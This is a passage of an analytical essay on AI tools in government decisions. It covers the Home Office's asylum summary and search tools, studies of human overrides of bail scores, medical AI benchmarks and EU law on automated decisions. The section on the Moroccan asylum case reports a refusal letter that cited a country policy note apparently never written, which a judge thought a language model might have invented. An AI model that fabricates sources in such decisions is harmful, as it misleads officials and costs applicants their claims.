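The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the review time, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The search tool saved 37 minutes, about 12 before the interview and 25 while the caseworker was writing the decision. The Home Office acknowledges that all these figures are based on staff reports about their own work.

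The confidence figures are weaker evidence than their frequent repetition suggests. If the 23% comes from the survey, as it seems to, it represents six people. The 5% represents two. Only eleven of those surveyed (42%) thought the summaries gave the right amount of information. Some interviewees complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript a fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

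Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office handled those cases in the ordinary way. This precaution was sensible, but it means the Home Office's finding that the tool did not appear to affect the quality of decisions applies only to summaries a specialist had already approved. The published results also don't break down the 9% by nationality or language, so outsiders can't tell whether some groups of applicants had more faulty summaries than others.

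Reviewers assessed the quality of a sample of decisions from each group and found that a similar proportion were sound. None of the reasons they recorded for faulting a decision related to the summary tool. The Home Office doesn't give the size of these samples or say whether the reviewers compared the summaries with the transcripts. A reviewer who sees a well-reasoned refusal might not realise that it omits an important answer on page 41 of the transcript.

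The Home Office did look at outcomes. For the summary tool, it found no significant difference between the groups for the most common nationality, and said the numbers were too small to fully test for differences across other characteristics. For the search tool, outcomes were similar across nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum.

These comparisons could have detected only a large effect. If caseworkers grant half of all claims, the grant rates in groups of 334 and 95 cases could differ by about eleven percentage points through chance alone. A tool that turned one grant in ten into a refusal would lower the rate from 50% to 45%, and the pilot would probably not have detected it. If the tool changed as many refusals into grants as grants into refusals, the grant rate would stay the same however many people it affected.

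The Home Office did not have caseworkers decide the same claim with and without the tool, so it never measured whether a summary or a generated answer changed any decision. It asked caseworkers instead, and in eleven interviews about the summary tool, none felt that a summary had influenced their decision. But this is weak evidence, because caseworkers can't report the effect of a fact they never saw.

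The Home Office added that the summaries had no potential to influence decisions, because the tool "does not replace any stage in the process". But a tool can influence a decision without replacing a stage. Users said the summary helped by orienting them to the basis of the claim, and someone who starts a 50-page transcript with a firm idea of what the claim is about may read it differently, for better or worse, from someone who starts without one.

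The government had no better figures a year later. In April 2026 an MP asked for the tools' error rates, and the minister's reply, published as the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), repeated the results of the 2024 pilots.

### New text, and a tool that cannot decide

In March 2026 the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson examined the tools in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group. They considered it important that both tools "create new text" for the caseworker instead of just indexing or organising the existing material. They wrote that the tools may filter out crucial information in doing so.

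The distinction between an index and new text is sound, though an index also selects material. An index of a transcript points a caseworker to the pages, so she can see that there is more to read, whereas new text can be read in place of them.

The barristers then applied ordinary public law. A caseworker must consider all the material facts. If she relies on a summary rather than the transcript, and the summary omits something relevant, she has failed to take a relevant consideration into account. If she relies on a summary that is wrong, her decision may rest on a material error of fact. Either defect could make the decision unlawful. The Home Office also has a duty to make reasonable enquiries, which in their view includes finding out how accurate the tools are and how they affect the quality of decisions.

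The barristers treat the decision as the caseworker's and argue that a bad summary can make it defective. Their argument is closer to the modest version of the critics' argument, and it is harder to rebut by pointing out that a person signs the decision.

Their conclusions are conditional, however, because the significant risk they describe arises if caseworkers rely on summaries instead of reading the originals. They also wrote before the summary tool was in general use and had only published information to work from. They were probably too harsh in assuming that caseworkers could not trace the search tool's answers back to the sources. Users in the pilot reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries, and the Home Office designed it so that staff need to open the full country note.

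Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum, set out the government's position in another written answer titled *Asylum* (2026) on 28 April 2026, the day after the summary tool became operational. He wrote that the tool is an aid to casework and that, because it has a human in the loop, it is "not possible for decision makers to use the tool to decide" a claim. He added that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes specific to the claimant before deciding, and that quality checks cover whether they have considered every document submitted in support of the claim.

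The first part of this reply is true in the sense that the tool issues no decisions, but the barristers never claimed that it did. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, Alsherif and Deen (2026) objected that both tools shape what the caseworker sees before she decides, and that a human signature at the end does not change this.

The duty to read everything is a much better answer. The barristers had found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material, but a minister said that they must. If they do, they will read page 41 even if the summary leaves it out. Alsherif and Deen point out that caseworkers have no duty to check the AI's output against its source, but someone who has read the whole transcript attentively still has a fair chance of noticing a serious omission.

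But the duty is hard to reconcile with the time saved. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, observes that the 23 minutes saved would otherwise be spent reviewing transcripts. He concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That doesn't quite follow, because the Home Office also wants the tool to help caseworkers refamiliarise themselves with a case. A caseworker who has already read the transcript or conducted the interview could save time weeks later by reading the summary instead of going back to the transcript. The published figures don't separate first readings from later ones, so they are consistent with both accounts.

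Working conditions make it less likely that every caseworker reads every page. According to EIN, a network for immigration advisers, the borders inspectorate found that managers in asylum casework focused on productivity, training was compressed and quality assurance was limited. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after around eleven months. New staff stand to gain the most from a summary, but they are probably also the least able to notice what it leaves out.

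### What would show that a summary changed an outcome

The Home Office could test claims made by both sides. It could take closed cases, remove the names, and give each file to several caseworkers who have not seen it before. Some would work from the transcript alone and others from the transcript and the summary.

Each file would need at least two caseworkers in each group, because caseworkers disagree about asylum claims even without AI. Suppose two caseworkers who have only the transcript reach different outcomes in 20 files out of 100. If a caseworker with the summary and one without it disagree in 28, the summary has probably made a difference. If they disagree in about 20, it probably hasn't, at least in files like these. Caseworkers with the summary might also agree with each other more often than those without it do. That would be an influence too, and perhaps a welcome one if they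 agreed on the right answer.

In a sharper version, researchers would remove one decisive fact from a summary, leave it in the transcript, and compare caseworkers' decisions with those of colleagues given a complete summary. If caseworkers read the transcript, as the minister says they must, most should find the fact, and the two groups' decisions should match. If refusals rose with the incomplete summary, the summary would have determined the outcome in some of those cases. Researchers couldn't ethically do this with live claims, but they could use invented or closed ones.

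Real cases could supply evidence as well, if the Home Office keeps each summary with its file. When a tribunal overturns a refusal, an auditor could check whether the fact that persuaded the tribunal was in the transcript but missing from the summary. Such a gap would not prove that the summary shaped the decision, since the caseworker may have read the fact in the transcript and given it little weight. Her refusal letter would often show whether she had considered it. The clearest sign of the summary's influence would be a mistake that appears in both the summary and the letter but not in the transcript. Part of the record already exists for the search tool. The Home Office logs every question that staff ask it and can audit them, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page.

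A changed outcome is not necessarily worse. A tired caseworker may miss page 41 on her own, and a good summary could bring it to her attention. Researchers would need experienced assessors to judge which outcome was right. The critics' argument is about who or what determines the outcome, so it would hold even for a tool that improved decisions on average, though people would then have less reason to object to the tool.

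### Checks on live summaries

The Home Office has published no test of this kind. But new data on how the tools perform in use have come out since June 2026, mostly through written parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* summarises the results, which the group published in October.

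Specialists at the Home Office checked 203 live summaries between April and July, and 22% failed. At a second stage they examined 56 summaries, and 30 failed again, which is 15% of the whole sample. Illingworth gives the first-stage counts as 139 passes and 45 fails, so 19 summaries seem to have fallen into neither group.

These rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, significantly so according to Open Rights Group, but the specialists were applying a different standard. In the pilot, they removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. According to Illingworth, a live summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores two or below for factual consistency. Specialists could therefore fail an accurate summary for not being useful, or pass one that would have been removed in the pilot, so comparing the rates doesn't show whether the tool has got worse.

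The marking form matters more to the critics' argument than the failure rate does. One of its five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Specialists score relevance, but Illingworth found that a low score cannot make a summary fail. A specialist who noticed a glaring omission could presumably still call the summary useless. Even so, the form gives the least weight to the fault that a caseworker is least likely to notice, and the 22% may not include summaries whose only fault is an omission.

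The 203 summaries were an estimated 0.3% of the cases handled in those months, assuming roughly 70,000 cases. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. A random sample of 203 would be large enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, but the other summaries went to caseworkers without the check that the Home Office had applied to every summary in the pilot. Its finding that decision quality held up came from the pilot, which was safer because of that check.

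Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which Illingworth found had received seven reports in four months. If live summaries fail at anything like the sampled rate, caseworkers must have come across many more bad ones than that. They may have noticed the faults, corrected for them from the transcript and not reported them, and Illingworth warns that voluntary channels always under-report. They may also have missed the faults. The Home Office can't tell which from the inbox, although knowing would do much to show whether its human in the loop has the effect that Wilson and colleagues ask about.

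The search tool now gets less scrutiny. In April, Norris wrote that specialists were still testing it, but in August his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that the testing had stopped. Open Rights Group found no equivalent quality control to replace it, and no independent inspection of either tool.

The time savings haven't shown up in the asylum system as a whole either. According to the group's analysis, the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims all affect these figures, so they don't show that the tools slowed anyone down. The minutes saved per case in the pilots are therefore still the only published evidence of a gain.

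### A country note that nobody could find

EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* reported that, when the barristers' opinion appeared, Open Rights Group expected it to help applicants challenge their refusals. The closest reported case so far is an Upper Tribunal ruling of 14 July 2026, which did not concern the lawfulness of either tool. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026), published on the news site Bladi.net, describes the ruling, drawing on The Guardian.

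A Moroccan woman sought asylum with her child. She said she had fled a forced marriage, rape and serious violence, and that her husband, a powerful criminal, would kill her if she returned. The Home Office refused the claim, citing its July 2021 country policy note on Morocco, which supposedly showed that she could safely go back. The first judge to hear her appeal relied on the same note when he dismissed it.

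The Upper Tribunal could not find the country policy and information note (CPIN) in public records, and the Home Office's own country information team could not confirm that it existed. The Law Platform quotes the judge as saying that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed". He thought the refusal letter had features consistent with the use of AI, so a language model might have fabricated the reference, but he stressed that this was unproven. He compared relying on the note to relying on false evidence, and found a procedural irregularity.

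The reports do not connect the letter to Asylum Policy Search or any other particular tool, and a person could have invented or garbled the reference, so the case is weak evidence about the asylum tools. It is better evidence for the first premise of the critics' argument, because a caseworker and then a judge gave weight to a document that neither can have read, and the woman lost both times. When pressed, the Home Office produced a different internal note, which it had never given to the tribunal and which did not conclude that Morocco was safe for a woman in her situation. Her claim is still in progress.

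The Upper Tribunal found the mistake because the letter cited a document by title and date, and someone looked for it. An omission from a summary of her interview would have left no citation to check, and the Home Office does not show applicants their summaries.

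## The case for automating openly instead of requiring a human sign-off

If a summary or a score can settle a case before anyone has thought about it, an organisation can give the person who signs a bigger part in the decision, or it can drop the signature, announce that the decision is automated, and give people a way to challenge the result. Supporters of open automation think a compulsory signature often makes decisions worse and harder to check.

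Advocates of open automation start from how people decide without software. An applicant gets one decision from one officer and never learns what another officer would have decided. People are also open to influences unrelated to the case. One study of American judges linked their decisions to whether the local football team had won that week. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same facts, but a language model may not. Judge Newsom's models worded their answers differently each time he repeated a question, so an organisation would have to test whether outcomes vary too.

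The council in the hardship example could run that test before the system handles any live cases. It could feed the system thousands of closed files, change one fact at a time, and see whether a different surname or another £200 in savings alters the result. An auditor could repeat the test a year later. An officer can't be tested this way because they would remember the file.

A nominal human check makes an automated system harder to test and challenge. Because the organisation records a human decision, it tests the officer's training instead of the system, and it tells applicants who want to challenge the system that an officer decided. An organisation that openly automates can't claim that the rules on automated decisions don't apply, and the law can then require safeguards, as UK law now does.

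A recommendation can also strongly influence outcomes even when a person formally makes the decision. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, though the court file would still record each decision as the judge's. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed how risky certain decisions were for judges, perhaps because a judge who follows one expects less blame if the defendant reoffends.

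### From Meehl's formulas to bail scores

The argument about accuracy is much older than today's AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using information about a person. A clinician reads the file, perhaps interviews the person, and forms a judgement. A statistical rule combines a few facts by a fixed formula, such as adding up points. Meehl collected about twenty studies of predictions such as who would complete a training course or return to prison. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

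Meehl thought people should sometimes depart from the formula. He imagined one that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. Most of the later argument about overrides, in which a decision-maker departs from what the system suggested, is about whether people can distinguish this kind of decisive fact from a hunch.

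Bail decisions in the United States can be checked against outcomes, because the court later learns whether a released defendant came back for trial and whether the police arrested him again. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) recounts a 2017 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a model on past bail cases. They estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, while reducing racial disparities. These estimates assume that the model chooses whom to release, which no court had tried.

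The same paper describes work from 2001 in which Dhami and Ayton accurately reproduced British bail decisions with simple decision trees that used only a few facts about each case. If that result holds, some judges already follow something like a formula that nobody has written down or tested.

### What 62 bail judges added

Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with a model. Under most real policies, the judge sees the model's score and can overrule it, so it is more useful to compare the score alone with the score plus a judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) makes that comparison for a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020.

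The city's tool used a points system to score each defendant from one to six on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored six on the risk of a new arrest. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, and 18% overall.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the risk score at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 83% with the lowest scores. Comparing only how often released defendants got into trouble would have favored strict judges. They release only the people who seem safest, so their figures can look good even if they are bad at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

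Some of those people had been jailed, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. The researchers got around this because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. For any given score, some judges released almost everyone at or below it. The researchers measured how misconduct changed as judges released more of that group, then extended the trend to the point where a judge would release all of them.

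On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase, without increasing the number of people released. About 90% of judges did worse than the score when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the score, so a person using a simple system can outperform the system alone.

The weaker and stronger judges overrode the score at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used facts the score left out. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant, released before trial, had been arrested for a serious violent offence. In a survey, the weaker judges put more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger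 judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.

Letting only the best tenth of judges override would be difficult because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably. Their politics and experience were also similar to those of the other judges. The only notable difference was that they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

This is good evidence about one kind of human check, in which judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that generally lasted under five minutes. A judge who questioned the defendant properly might learn more. The study also counts a new arrest as misconduct, so any unfairness in whom the police arrest affects its results.

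Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendation made worse hires. Most departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification in how patients responded. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

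### When an override helps

An example shows why a human sign-off can improve or worsen the results. Suppose each of the hardship office's 200 applications has a right answer, award or refuse. Working alone, the system would get 170 right and the officer 160. They disagree on 50 applications, and since there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time, the officer in 20 cases and the system in 30.

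| What the officer does | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 170 |
| Overrides 20 files, choosing well | 20 | 14 | 6 | 178 |
| Overrides 20 files, choosing at random from the 50 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 166 |
| Overrides whenever she disagrees | 50 | 20 | 30 | 160 |

If a reviewer overrides the system *d* times and a share *p* of those overrides are right, the number of correct decisions changes by *d*(2*p* − 1). Her overrides therefore increase the number of correct decisions only if more than half of them are right, however accurate she is in general.

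The last row is a problem for information-tool policies. An officer who always acts on her own view is only as accurate as she would be without the system. If the system is better than she is, she can improve on it only by deferring to it in many of the cases where she disagrees, and overriding it when she has information it lacks. Yet guidance on AI generally calls for independent judgement, which seems closer to the last row than to the second.

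When one mistake is worse than the other, the share of overrides that must be right to make them worthwhile is no longer half. Suppose the council considers wrongly refusing someone with a broken boiler three times as bad as wrongly paying someone. Overrides that turn refusals into awards are then worthwhile if more than a quarter of them are right, while overrides that turn awards into refusals must be right more than three-quarters of the time. This is a reason to keep a person for refusals and automate awards, as Norfolk did.

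People have a poor record of choosing when to override an algorithm. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) collects experiments in which people discounted accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. It also cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release defendants, which increases detention.

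Overrides can also change who suffers from the mistakes. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a reform in Kentucky in which judges ignored lenient recommendations for Black defendants more often than for similar white defendants, so a tool meant to reduce detention increased the racial gap in releases. In Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect narrowed the gap between Black and white children that their tool would have produced. A council could not tell in advance whether overrides would widen or narrow such a gap, so it would have to record them and check their effect.

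### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This casts doubt on the assumption, often made by defenders of human sign-off, that a person and a system will catch each other's mistakes.

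According to MIT Sloan, where Malone teaches, combinations of people and AI did best where people already outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involved creating something. Where people did worse than the AI, giving them the final decision tended to lower accuracy. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where AI alone reached 73% accuracy and did better without a person deciding.

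All of those experiments took place before the middle of 2024, so they provide little evidence about how people work with current models. Many also tested volunteers on tasks outside their jobs. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from a randomised trial in a working court, and these favour the human.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. In a random half of 1,891 cases, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation. When the judge did not see them, the decision differed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing them raised agreement with the recommendation by about 5.6 percentage points and had no significant effect on accuracy, measured by whether people who went free were arrested again.

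The recommendations alone did worse than the judge, mainly because they would have demanded cash from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model deciding the same cases also did worse. The preference for the judge depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. The judge was clearly preferable to the score when an unnecessary demand for cash was treated as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that led to a new arrest.

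Ben-Michael and colleagues' results conflict with those of Angelova and colleagues partly because the two studies used different methods. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a rule that used the score to release exactly as many people, which tests only how well the score ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations unchanged, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. Wisconsin could have made them more lenient by changing a threshold, though that would have meant more arrests among those released. The two courts also used different tools and had different judges, so the answer is unlikely to be the same everywhere.

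Neither trial tested a person working with a language model, which is what information-tool policies now mostly permit. Laboratory evidence on older tools is a poor guide to how much people would defer to a language model. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judging, reports an experiment in which people changed their prediction after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases. A risk score is just a number, whereas a language model produces reasons in fluent prose, which may well persuade more people, even when the reasons are wrong.

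### Very hard cases, in simulation

In April 2026 *Science* published tests of a 2024 OpenAI model on medical reasoning tasks, including 76 real emergency cases. According to the press release, the model outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, who works on medical AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but called that statement too optimistic. The model gave a second opinion on each patient's diagnosis but did not make decisions in real time or manage anyone's care.

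The gap was wider in a study Microsoft announced in October. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) introduced results for MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models as a simulated panel of doctors. Most medical AI receives all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains, but MAI-DxO has to choose what to ask, decide which tests to order, and revise its diagnosis as the answers arrive.

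EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the system's scores on 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and on a set of more typical emergency cases.

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases, with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| Very hard cases, without them | – | 22% |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

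Looking things up raised the physicians' score by 14 points but still left them 47 points behind the AI system. This weakens the case for treating AI as one more reference work and leaving the rest to the doctor. If both scores apply to the same hard cases, the system is wrong in 17% of them, so the physician can be right when the system is wrong in at most 17% of cases. Even then, the system would be right and the physician wrong in 64%. When only one of them had the correct diagnosis, it would be the physician at most 21% of the time. A physician who overrode the system whenever they disagreed would do a lot of harm.

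However, simulated cases leave out much of the work. Every patient in the journal's cases had something unusual and serious, so those cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in somebody with a headache. The emergency cases partly address this limitation. If a participant orders a test the real patient never had, the simulation makes up a plausible result. No simulated patient is frightened, in pain, confused about when the symptoms began, or unwilling to have another scan.

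The physicians were generalists working alone, and in a hospital they would have consulted a specialist about many of these cases. The study measured whether the diagnosis was correct, not whether the treatment was good or the patient recovered. It also didn't test physicians working with MAI-DxO. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but it will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. Even if the system does better, the study could leave open whether a doctor should be able to overrule it.

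### Being heard by someone

Opponents of open automation can accept every figure above and still want a human sign-off, because some of their reasons have nothing to do with accuracy and would remain even if the system improved.

Someone who may lose her liberty, her children or her right to stay in a country can reasonably ask for a hearing before a person who is able to change his mind. If nobody considers what she says, she has grounds for complaint even when the decision is correct. A hearing shows her respect, and people accept defeat more readily from a process in which they took part. This argument for a human decision is strongest in asylum claims, criminal trials and child protection, where the outcome often depends on whether to believe someone. It is weak for a parking permit, and weaker still for an award such as a voucher, because someone who has already received it has no reason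 to want a hearing.

But it is an argument for hearings, which a signature does not provide. The defendants that Angelova and colleagues studied appeared by video from jail before a judge who typically asked them nothing and had already decided. A system that openly automated refusals and then offered each person twenty minutes with an official who could reverse the decision might serve them better. But people who are ill or frightened, or who speak little English, are the least likely to ask for a hearing, so where the stakes are high it would have to be held without a request and before the decision takes effect.

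### Broken legs, and goals without a score

Meehl's professor is the best accuracy-based argument for a human veto. A system that learns from past cases, or follows rules based on them, can't account for a fact that isn't in its input. The staff in Pennsylvania had access to such facts. When a software fault made their tool display some wrong scores, they overrode many of the errors because they had the rest of the file.

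This reply is strong where circumstances vary a lot or have just changed. A new hardship fund has no past cases, and a savings rule is likely to give the wrong result for the applicant who can't reach her savings. The reply is weaker for large numbers of similar decisions with reliable data, such as checking whether a student's exam results meet the published entry grades. Supporters of automation would have the system refer unusual files to a person, as Norfolk's did when its result for a bank statement was uncertain. That works only when the system can detect that a file is unusual, and it can't detect a broken leg that isn't in the data.

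All of the override studies also need a right answer to compare decisions with. American bail cases have one, because the law allows the judge to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing is different, since a judge may weigh punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation together, and a score usually predicts only part of what the judge is weighing. A judge who departs from the score may be pursuing a goal it doesn't measure. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* makes the broader point that accuracy may not be the most important goal of a judicial system.

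So the 90% figure can't be used to decide whether judges should follow a score when they pass sentence. The reply is equally strong for university admissions and for hardship grants, where an officer has to decide what counts as "pressing need". It is weak where the law has already set a single measurable test. Supporters of automation can answer that a council should choose between competing goals in public and write the choice into the system, instead of leaving it to whichever officer handles the case. That is attractive for choices a council can foresee, such as how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful award, but it is hard to do for decisions about mercy.

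### The same mistake everywhere

Sixty-two judges each make different mistakes. A defendant who is assigned a harsh judge is unlucky, but that judge's harshness affects only the cases he or she hears. If a hundred councils use a single system that misreads notice accounts as available savings, every applicant with a notice account loses out and can't avoid the error by moving to another town that uses the system.

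Correlated errors are most serious where people cannot apply elsewhere and where mistakes take a long time to surface. Asylum meets both conditions, because there is only one Home Office and a person wrongly sent back may never be able to report the error. Job applications come close if most large employers in an industry buy the same screening software, because a candidate it underrates could be rejected by all of them without learning why. Correlated errors matter less for small payments that a council can quickly correct and backdate.

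Consistency also makes such an error easier to find. An auditor who notices three wrongful refusals over notice accounts can search for the rest, fix the rule once and reopen every affected case, whereas a bad habit shared by forty officers might go unnoticed for years. Human sign-off guards against the error only if the officers' mistakes are independent of the system's. In the worked example, the officer and the system were both wrong about ten files, so no override could have corrected them. If she reads the system's summary instead of the file, that number will probably rise. A council worried about correlated errors might gain more from having officers decide a random sample of files without seeing the system's output than from having them sign all 200.

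## Where the law draws the line

An officer who signs every letter satisfies her employer's policy, but her signature doesn't settle whether the law treats the outcome as her decision. Legislators wrote many of the relevant rules with credit scores and benefit calculations in mind, before an official could ask a chatbot to summarise a file. The wording also varies. Some laws cover decisions based "solely" on automated processing, while others cover tools that "substantially replace" a person or merely assist one. The same use of a tool can therefore fall under one law and not another.

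### "Based solely on automated processing"

The oldest of these wordings is in France's data protection law of 6 January 1978, to which *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the present EU rule. Under that law, a judge could not base a decision that assessed human behaviour on an automated profile of the person at all, while an official or a company could use such a profile as long as it was not the only basis. A 1995 EU directive adopted the weaker rule, giving people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, keeps that wording.

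Under the SCHUFA judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), Article 22 of the GDPR applies when three conditions are met. The outcome has to count as a decision, nothing but automated processing can lie behind it, and its effect on the person has to be legal or similarly significant. A refused grant easily meets the third condition. Article 22 then forbids the decision unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

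National laws can narrow the second of those exceptions. In Germany, an authority may issue a fully automated administrative decision only if a legal provision allows it and the case involves no discretion or margin of judgement. A routine tax assessment can qualify, but a hardship grant that depends on "pressing need" could not, however accurate the software.

Most disputes are about the word "solely". In guidelines of 2017, the EU's data protection authorities ruled out the reading that any human involvement is enough, which would have let an organisation escape Article 22 by having someone press a button. As Rijo explains, human involvement has to be meaningful, so a decision stays under Article 22 if the reviewer rubber-stamps every score. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data, though the guidelines set no minimum time for doing so.

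Some automated decisions have no human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for letting software cut drivers off from their work. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, describes how, between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent.

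The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the French regulator, CNIL, worked on it with the Dutch one. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the deactivations counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". They clearly affected drivers, who can't earn while their accounts are blocked. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. Based on the figures in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%. The regulator says Uber has stopped the practice. Uber has appealed, so no court has yet confirmed the fine.

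The case is a poor guide to information-tool policies, because those policies always involve a person. In 2023, Amsterdam's court of appeal decided a more instructive case, brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed over alleged fraud. Uber said that specialist staff had reviewed the drivers' cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic, and it treated the dismissals as automated. An organisation that relies on a human reviewer may therefore have to prove what the reviewer did.

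### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held about her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the decisions.

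The CJEU rejected this reasoning, which is the same as that behind information-tool policies but applied to a company instead of a software tool. The court held that the concept of a decision is broad enough to include calculating a score. For the effect on borrowers, it relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. If the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and the score therefore plays "a determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

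The German court had also pointed out that the opposite answer would leave OQ with a right to an explanation but no way to get one. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it would not count as having made a decision, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, the least clear point in the case was whether the score counted as a decision, and the judges settled it by relying on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The ruling therefore depends on how lenders use the score in practice. If they had often lent to people with low scores after looking at their circumstances, the score might not have counted as a decision.

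The SCHUFA ruling comes closer than any other to the critics' claim that shaping a decision is part of making it. But it concerned a score that predicts behaviour, and a summary of a hardship file makes no prediction. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", so it isn't limited to profiling, and a court could extend the ruling's reasoning to a summary that regularly determined the outcome of cases, though that would be a considerable extension. SCHUFA was also a separate company from the lender. A council that runs its own tool can't claim that someone else holds the explanation, so the gap in legal protection that worried the German court would be smaller.

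Showing that an official draws strongly on a tool is harder than it looks. Suppose the hardship office's software ranks 200 applications by need, and the officer refuses 57 of the 60 lowest-ranked. That resembles the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA. But if colleagues who never saw the ranking would have refused 55 of the same 60, the ranking has probably changed few outcomes, and the high rate of agreement mostly reflects how weak those applications were. If they would have refused only 35, the ranking has a large effect on the decisions. An organisation that wants to rely on its officers' independence would need to know what officers decide without the ranking, but few organisations collect those figures.

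Article 22 has not changed yet, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that the text would also have made clear that an organisation may automate a decision even where a human could have taken it. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would replace a prohibition with something looser. EDRi's later article, *The Digital Omnibus*, reported that a first compromise draft among the member states no longer included the change to Article 22.

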